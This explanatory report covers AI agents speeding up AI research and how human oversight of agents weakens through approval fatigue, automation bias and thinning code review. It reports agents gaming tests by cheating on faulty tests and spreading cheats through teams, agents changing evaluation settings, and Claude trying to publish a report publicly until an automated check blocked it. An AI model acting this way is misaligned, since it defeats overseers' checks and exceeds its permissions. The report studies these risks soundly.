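Suppose researchers wonder whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. An agent writes the code for a small trial, runs it and reports the result. Because it works quickly, the researchers can try ten mixtures in the time one used to take. They use the best mixture in the next large training run. The new model is a better research assistant than the old one, so the next round of trials goes faster.

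An AI system that could do all of this without people, including deciding what to improve, would be capable of full "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company has not reached that point but warns that it could before most institutions are ready.

Amdahl's law applies to this loop too. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to produce a new model, with three months for programming and analysis, two for experiments and training runs, and one for deciding what to try. Agents that halve the programming and analysis time cut the total to 4.5 months. If the next model halves that time again, the total falls to 3.75 months, and a third halving brings it to about 3.4. Each generation saves less time than the one before, and the total can't fall below three months unless agents also save computing time or take over some of the decisions.

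Computing power limits research because every experiment uses chips that the laboratory could use for training or customers. Agents can help by making code more efficient, so that it needs less computing power. Anthropic tests this by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training.

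Gains in real training can be much smaller. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. This cut total training time by about 1%, which implies that the calculation accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Saving 1% on a very expensive training run is worthwhile, but it won't start a rapid cycle of improvement.

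Limited human attention can also slow the loop. Anthropic found that its engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. A second copy of Claude now reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service.

Agents are weakest at choosing experiments. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore useful when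 a researcher has gone wrong, but would often make a good plan worse.

Agents do better once someone has defined success. In another Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

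Anthropic replies that AI has mostly advanced through incremental work, in which researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. The company argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose research problems well. But in the six-month example, the acceleration fades unless agents also reduce the time spent on computing and decisions, and the evidence that they can is much weaker.

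### What Anthropic found in its own workforce

The most detailed account of a company working this way is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, an October 2026 study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at MIT and one works for the software company Atlassian. The study draws on staff surveys, 17 interviews, and internal records of AI use, calendars, messages and hiring decisions.

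By August 2026, agents directed by employees were running for about six times as many hours as those employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people. For agents, they added up the running time of each agent and any helpers it started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An employee who kept six agents running side by side for 40 hours would therefore reach the sixfold figure even if she used none of their output. The ratio is a good measure of how intensively employees use agents, but it can't show that agents did six times as much work as people.

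In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, so faster agents alone would save little time. Employees can get more done by running several agents at once, but they then have to divide their attention. One employee told researchers about "an army of Claudes", all asking for attention (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

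Managing agents has become a large part of the work. Writing instructions, coordinating agents and checking their results made up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. Outside the technical departments, reading everything that agents wrote would take more than half of an employee's week, so presumably a lot of it goes unread. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though the company's rapid growth explains part of that.

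Code commits (saved sets of changes to a program) per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and mid-2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that contracts handled per legal employee rose 3.1 times and deals per salesperson 1.7 times. Demand for Anthropic's products was growing quickly anyway, so agents may explain little of the increase in deals.

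The evidence on code is better because it comes from tracking the same employees before and after they adopted coding agents. Their output rose, but people with ambitious projects may have adopted agents sooner and would have produced more anyway. Engineers didn't correct or delete agents' code more often than code written by people, but code can survive for a long time without being useful.

More commits don't mean proportionally more finished products. In research cited by Diario TI, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 500,000 programmers who use GitHub and found that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits by 240%, projects by 80% and released versions by only 30%. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In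 March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

The study also found that after early 2025, junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of the technical departments and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and technical hiring still grew, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs. For example, 27 juniors would make up 27% of 100 hires but only 9% of 300. But job advertisements for juniors have fallen sharply since December 2025, and about a third of machine learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Agents therefore probably account for part of the change.

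The researchers suggest that Anthropic may be an early sign of what will happen at other companies, but they warn against generalising from a laboratory that uses its own models. An ordinary firm would pay list price for six agents per employee and have fewer people who know how to fix them.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI had written more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Engineers completely delegated 11.9% of changes in September, up from 7.5% in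 April.

DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. The difference is not statistically significant, but a few months of data are too little to show whether the rate changed. If the faster rate were real and continued, DeepMind would make a year's worth of progress at the earlier rate in a little over nine months. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

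The two companies measured the effects of agents differently:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Over 75% of production code |
| Effect on research | Staff estimated four times the output | No significant overall speed-up |
| Main evidence for that effect | Poll of 130 research staff | Survey of 12 senior staff and an index of 92 tests |

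Both findings can be true. A researcher may write and test code four times as fast while the laboratory produces better models at nearly the same rate, because computing and decisions take as long as before. Anthropic asked people about their own output. DeepMind also measured the resulting models, which is closer to what matters for the feedback loop.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic. In an interview published at the end of November, he said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems helping people to design, train and debug new models. He intends to keep people in charge of the process because of concerns about losing control, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says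 AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

The situation could have changed between the report and the interview. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* reports that DeepMind released Argon in September and three more Gemini 4 models in October and November. But the four models serve different purposes, such as fast responses or advanced research, so they don't represent four generations of progress. Kavukcuoglu also gave no measurement that outsiders could compare with the October index.

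The company also has different incentives in the two settings. In an interview, the head of an AI lab benefits from convincing investors and customers that progress is accelerating, especially when Google's parent company plans to spend around $205 billion in a year. In a safety report, the company benefits from a low estimate, because finding rapid self-improvement could oblige it to take extra precautions. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, but an assessment by an independent party with access to the same records would be more convincing than either.

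### The larger prize

AI labs could aim mainly to automate AI research, or to sell agents that do ordinary work across the economy. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of the value would come from ordinary work. They were responding to people such as Dario Amodei, who had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of them through research.

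Erdil and Barnett point out that research and development has historically accounted for only about 20% of labour productivity growth. They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides reasoning well, a researcher has to carry out long projects, keep track of a lot of information and work with more than text. An AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research.

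Their second argument shows at most that AI would become capable of both kinds of work at about the same time. Employers might still adopt it for one much sooner than the other. A laboratory can change its own procedures in weeks, without persuading customers or regulators, while AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators. AI research could therefore be largely automated while insurers and hospitals were still connecting agents to their records.

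The case for concentrating on AI research depends on faster progress, because a laboratory can't save much by replacing its staff. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. Even if each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $3.5 billion, around a twentieth of its annualised revenue in July. Automating their work would matter much more if it let Anthropic sell a model to millions of customers a year early. That depends on the same limits of computing, attention and judgement, about which experts disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, describes some observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who regard AI research tools as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

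For now, AI companies can give the same coding agent to employees and customers, and sales pay for the chips that research needs. The two uses compete when computing power runs short. The Decoder reports that OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for training and running other models. A company that expected AI research to speed up sharply would have reason to keep more of its chips, or its best model, for its own staff.

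### Use before release

Employees get new models first, so some of the heaviest use of a model happens before outsiders can test it. Anthropic's published charts of its engineers' work show a separate period of internal access to Mythos Preview before its release. During such a period, an agent may write code for the next model, change the tests that measure it or run commands on the computers that train it. Outside experts who first examine the model on its release date are too late to prevent mistakes in this work. In the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI, for example, agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers.

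Internal use also has safety benefits, because employees can notice faults before customers suffer from them. Releasing each model as soon as it finished training would expose many more people to its mistakes. But employees are under pressure to work quickly, and customers can't report problems with a model they have never used.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It requires a public report on a new model only when the company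 makes the model available to others.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company therefore doesn't have to tell the public how many hours its agents run, how much code they write or how often they act without approval. Similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

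Companies can choose to cover internal use in more detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, addresses the risks of developing and using models as well as making them available. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes procedures for detecting dangerous abilities throughout a model's life, not only at release.

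Much of what the public knows about internal use comes from figures the companies chose to publish, such as Anthropic's count of agent hours and DeepMind's 88%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that leading laboratories are disclosing less than they used to. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. But a laboratory that found a way to speed up its research would have a strong commercial reason to keep the details from its rivals.

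## How supervision changes as people use agents more

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how people supervise its agent Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

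The longest turns also got longer. In autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But the median turn took only about 45 seconds, so Claude usually handed control back quickly.

### Better-aimed monitoring or declining care

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each action in advance and can refuse a bad one, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing.

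Alternatively, people may get tired of the prompts and stop checking. They could still interrupt more often than newcomers because, with the prompts off, interrupting is their only way to stop an action. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

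The heaviest users may have been different from other users and may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day.

To choose between the two explanations, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions users stop. Suppose Claude attempts ten harmful actions in 1,000 turns and newcomers refuse six of them. Experienced users interrupt 90 of those turns. They supervise better than newcomers if eight of their interruptions stop a harmful action, and worse if only two do. Anthropic could measure this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of users who agree to it, and following the same people for months.

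### Clicking through approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative. A research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

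This is good evidence that people become less careful within a session, but it can't show what happens over months of use. It may also exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It was replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action. This check blocked 89% of the same commands.

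Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the pattern approval fatigue and blame how developers design agents. Users must pursue their own goal while judging each step and foreseeing its consequences, and the agent decides when to ask for their approval.

People still examine some requests, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt may contain only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could do anything. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 cases of automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt didn't make the command's effect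 clear. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code found a similar division of attention. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, in that people keep paying attention to goals and plans, and many stop reading individual commands.

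Agreeing to a plan and then clicking through the prompts works until a command does something the plan didn't mention. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. An employee who had agreed to share the report and was clicking through prompts might have approved it.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in this mode as under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The use of automatic approval will now be a poor measure of how much users trust agents, because many users will have it without choosing it.

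### When review stops paying

A firm can also have sound financial reasons to stop checking. In the cost model, the value of reviewing one task is:

(1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *H*)

The value of reviewing an agent's work is the chance that the work is bad, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times what the firm saves by redoing the task at cost *H* instead of taking the loss *L*. Review is worthwhile only while this value exceeds *r*, the cost of the review.

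In the software example, *L* − *H* is $600, and a $50 review catches 90% of bad fixes. If the agent is right 80% of the time, review is worth $108 per fix, so the firm keeps it. Once the agent is right more than about 91% of the time, review is worth less than $50, and a firm that wants to minimise its costs drops it.

| How often the agent is right | Does the firm review? | Bad fixes that nobody catches | Expected loss from them, per fix | Total cost per fix |
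|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 2% | $20 | $152 |
| 90% | Yes | 1% | $10 | $106 |
| 92% | No | 8% | $80 | $90 |
| 95% | No | 5% | $50 | $60 |
| 98% | No | 2% | $20 | $30 |

A more reliable agent can therefore cause more harm per task. When the agent improves from 80% to 95%, the firm's total cost falls by $92 per fix, but the expected loss from uncaught failures rises from $20 to $50. That loss doesn't fall back to $20 until the agent is right 98% of the time. Because each fix is cheaper, the firm will probably also delegate more work. If the firm goes from delegating 100 fixes a month to 300, uncaught failures rise from two a month to 15.

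The result is more extreme than in Lijo's model because here the firm pays for either a full review or none. Spot checks on, say, a random tenth of the fixes would be worth more than the formula implies, because a firm that stops reviewing stops learning how often its agent is right. If a new version of the agent were right only 85% of the time, that firm would find out only after wrong fixes had caused damage.

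### Automation bias and missed defects

People tend to check reliable machines badly, which lowers *d*, the reviewer's success rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience didn't remove the bias, though the figures can't be applied directly to hospitals because the suggestions were simulated.

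People can be just as passive in physical danger. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Reviewing an agent that is nearly always right is the same kind of task. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so *d* may be lowest for the tasks where *r* is already high.

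In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people review a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

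In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often their extra checks couldn't reveal the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, found that some of them took shortcuts too, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

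If reviewers in the software example caught only 28 of 71 bad fixes, review would be worth about $47 per fix, less than its $50 cost, even with an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time. A firm with inattentive reviewers could therefore conclude that review wastes money, when it would gain more by improving the review. The comparison is rough because a real agent also makes visible mistakes, which people catch more easily.

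Programming skill helped the participants find hidden defects, but experience with agents didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Participants did much better in the second half of the study, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Firms could test whether reviewers improve when told what they missed.

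If good review depends on skill, people who delegate most of their work may gradually become worse at checking it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Medical evidence on this is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of colonoscopies in which doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had been using AI. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, found no clear loss of skill. The evidence for programmers is still mostly personal impressions. One student, for example, told Dissanayake and colleagues that her coding skills were getting rusty.

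### Code review inside companies

Evidence from workplaces shows that people review a smaller share of the work when agents produce more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

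Even so, engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. Perhaps the skipped reviews would have caught few serious faults, or AI reviewers caught them instead. Some faults may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code, writing about 9% more comments on it than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in a larger collection of code, with 54,000 to 162,000 changes per quarter. Human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The rate fell for code with and without traces of AI, so reviewers may be short of time for all reviews. But the rate would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers kept writing the same number of comments on each.

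AI reviewers haven't clearly solved the problem of keeping up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that 82% had used AI for review, but using it was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. This may be partly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but not additional serious ones, and saved no time. Amazon has reportedly relied on people instead, requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. That puts skilled people in charge of review, but it also gives more work to a small group whose attention is already scarce.

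### Restrictions, low-risk actions and questions from agents

So far, most agents have had limited opportunity to do damage. Only a fifth of the large companies in PYMNTS's study would let agents complete tasks. Anthropic's February study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a single one could do serious harm.

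A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved less often in complex work (67%) than in the simplest work (87%). A person can easily approve a one-line edit, but approving each of several hundred steps takes most of a day.

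Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These stops make automatic approval safer, provided the agent can detect its own uncertainty. The mailbox agent described earlier, for instance, would ask about the bank only if it detected the fraud warnings among the offers.

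### Teams of agents

Supervision becomes harder when agents work in teams, because each added agent produces more work to check while the number of reviewers stays the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before anything fails. Agents in a team also read and build on each other's work, so one agent's bad behaviour can spread to the rest.

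*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Even so, 7% of the agents working alone cheated.

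Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. At these rates, about one of 16 agents working separately would cheat, compared with about 15 in a team of 16 where everyone had seen one accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection if other agents could still read it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The timing of an honest agent's warning to the team also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with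 2% of the others.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results can't show how often cheating starts in real companies.

If bad work spreads like this, early review is worth much more than the cost model's estimate. Suppose one bad fix leads to 14 copies, and the original and each copy do $1,000 of damage, for a total loss of $15,000. A $50 review that stops the fix before other agents see it is then worth about $657, even with an agent that is right 95% of the time. A firm that checks only the team's finished work would miss most of this benefit. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

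## When the cost of an agent's failure falls on others

The cost model treats a mistake as the firm's own loss, but much of the damage can fall on other people. Economists call this an external cost, meaning harm to people who didn't make the decision that caused it. If an insurer's agent wrongly refuses a claim for a damaged roof, the insurer may lose a customer and spend some time on complaints, while the customer may have to pay for a new roof.

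This example uses the large insurance claim from the cost model and assumes that the employee never makes a mistake. She costs $200 per claim. The agent costs $5 and is wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake that gets through does $20,000 of damage. A $120 review catches 70% of the mistakes. The example also assumes that the insurer bears only 5% of the damage, or $1,000 per mistake, because few customers appeal and even fewer sue.

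| Who decides the claim | Cost to the insurer | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Agent, with review | $169 | $570 | $739 |
| Agent, without review | $105 | $1,900 | $2,005 |

The insurer spends least by replacing the employee with an agent and skipping review, but that option has the highest total cost when customers' losses are included. It saves the insurer $95 per claim and costs its customers $1,900. Review would spare customers $1,330 of that but save the insurer only $56, less than half of what the review costs.

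This can happen without anyone at the insurer being callous. A manager who compares the agent's cost with the payroll will see a saving, because the accounts don't include the losses of customers who accept a wrong refusal.

### Which firms would go first

Now suppose that agents gradually get better at deciding claims, and that three insurers differ only in how much of the damage they bear. Each one delegates as soon as an agent becomes cheaper for it than the employee:

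| Share of the damage the insurer bears | How often the agent must be right before the insurer delegates | Does it review? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.5% | No |
| 50% | 97.6% | Yes |
| 100% | 98.8% | Yes |

The least exposed insurer adopts when the agent still gets nearly one claim in five wrong and customers lose an average of about $3,700 per claim. The fully exposed insurer waits until the agent gets about one claim in 80 wrong. The firms that suffer least from the harm they cause may therefore adopt first, when agents are least reliable. Firms often review agents' work less as they use agents more, which would make this worse because these early adopters have the least reason to reverse the decline.

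Adoption so far doesn't closely fit the pattern of companies using agents first where failures harm others. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, and they usually suffer from their own bad code before anyone else does. Easy checking and low set-up costs seem to have mattered more than who is harmed by mistakes. The pattern is more likely in work where mistakes harm customers or strangers, such as debt collection, hiring or mass emailing, and less likely where a regulator or the press would notice.

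### Criminals and armed forces

Criminals are the extreme case because they bear almost none of the damage they do and often profit from it. If a fraudster's agent sends a clumsy message to the wrong person, the fraudster loses a few cents and tries someone else, so he has little reason to wait for a reliable agent or to review its work. Failure can still hurt criminals, since a failed break-in can alert the victim and AI companies close the criminal accounts they catch. But under the cost model, criminals are still among the earliest adopters.

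Some malicious users adopted agents early. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, at a time when most firms had no agents or were only experimenting with them. Most used AI to prepare attacks, and only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample included only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so it probably left out people who tried something once and gave up.

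Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the months up to August 2026, describes individuals and small groups attacking many victims at once. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, attackers took access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. Another attacker used a victim's stolen AI account for about three weeks, so someone else even paid to run the agent. The cases also include espionage against more than 20 government and defence organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* links this espionage to Russia. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

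Ordinary criminals seem to have gained much less. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little disruption from AI. Skilled criminals used AI for routine programming, much as other programmers do, while beginners got more use out of existing ready-made scripts than out of AI. AI made the most difference in schemes that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts. The safeguards built into AI models also appeared to limit misuse.

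*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found that on Dread, a large darknet forum, generative AI had spread quickly through communities that share knowledge about fraud but had hardly reached those that deal with forging documents, targeting banks and laundering money. Forum posts are an imperfect measure of use, because beginners like to talk about new tools and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet.

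These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out governments and organised crime groups, which feature heavily in Anthropic's cases. The data from Dread end in January 2026, before many of the attacks that Anthropic describes.

Police evidence also suggests that agents were not yet central to most online crime. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraudsters already use generative AI to personalise their messages and to screen victims by telephone, but that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime". Europol expects agentic AI to play a larger role and make online fraud much worse. The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year. AI's real share is probably higher, because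 victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it, but the figure includes AI tools that aren't agents.

So far, then, agents have mainly let capable attackers do more with fewer people. They have changed much less for the average fraudster.

Armed forces use agents to harm others, but they lose their own people if an agent fails at the wrong moment, so commanders have a strong reason to want reliable systems. The chain of command also holds someone responsible for using them. The pressure to take people out of decisions comes mainly from fear that an enemy will act faster. Civilians near a target suffer much of the harm from a mistake, and they can rarely sue.

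### How competition lowers care

Competition may lead a firm to take less care than it wants to. Suppose an insurer wants its employees to keep handling large claims, out of concern for its customers. A rival switches to agents whose decisions nobody reviews, saves $95 per claim and cuts its premiums. If customers can't see how either company decides claims, many will choose the cheaper one, and the careful insurer will have to copy its rival or lose business.

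AI builders can face the same problem, on top of pressure from investors and suppliers to release products quickly. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

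A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, *e*, is how much the teams mind losing to each other. If everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability, and the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team will cut safety and overtake whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the leader can't stay ahead with a safety level above Δ/*e*.

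If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. The same team would choose perfect safety if it had no rival or if enmity fell to 0.2. With no lead, safety falls to zero, even though every team would prefer a safe defeat to a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams can raise the risk, and so can giving teams more information about each other's capabilities.

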